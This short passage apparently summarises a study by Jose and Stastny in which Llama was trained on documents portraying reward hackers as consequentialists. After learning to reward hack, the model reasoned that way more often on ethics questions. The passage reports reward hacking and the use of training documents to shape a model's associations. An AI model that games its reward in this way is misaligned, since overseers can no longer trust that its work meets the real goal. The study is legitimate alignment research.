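The same method worked when the researchers used it to create an association with reward hacking rather than break one. They trained Llama on documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After the model learned to reward hack, its answers to ethical questions used that kind of reasoning much more often. Jose and Stastny suspect the documents couldn't undo the association between reward hacking and bad character because pretraining had already made it too strong, but they tested only one model and one training environment.
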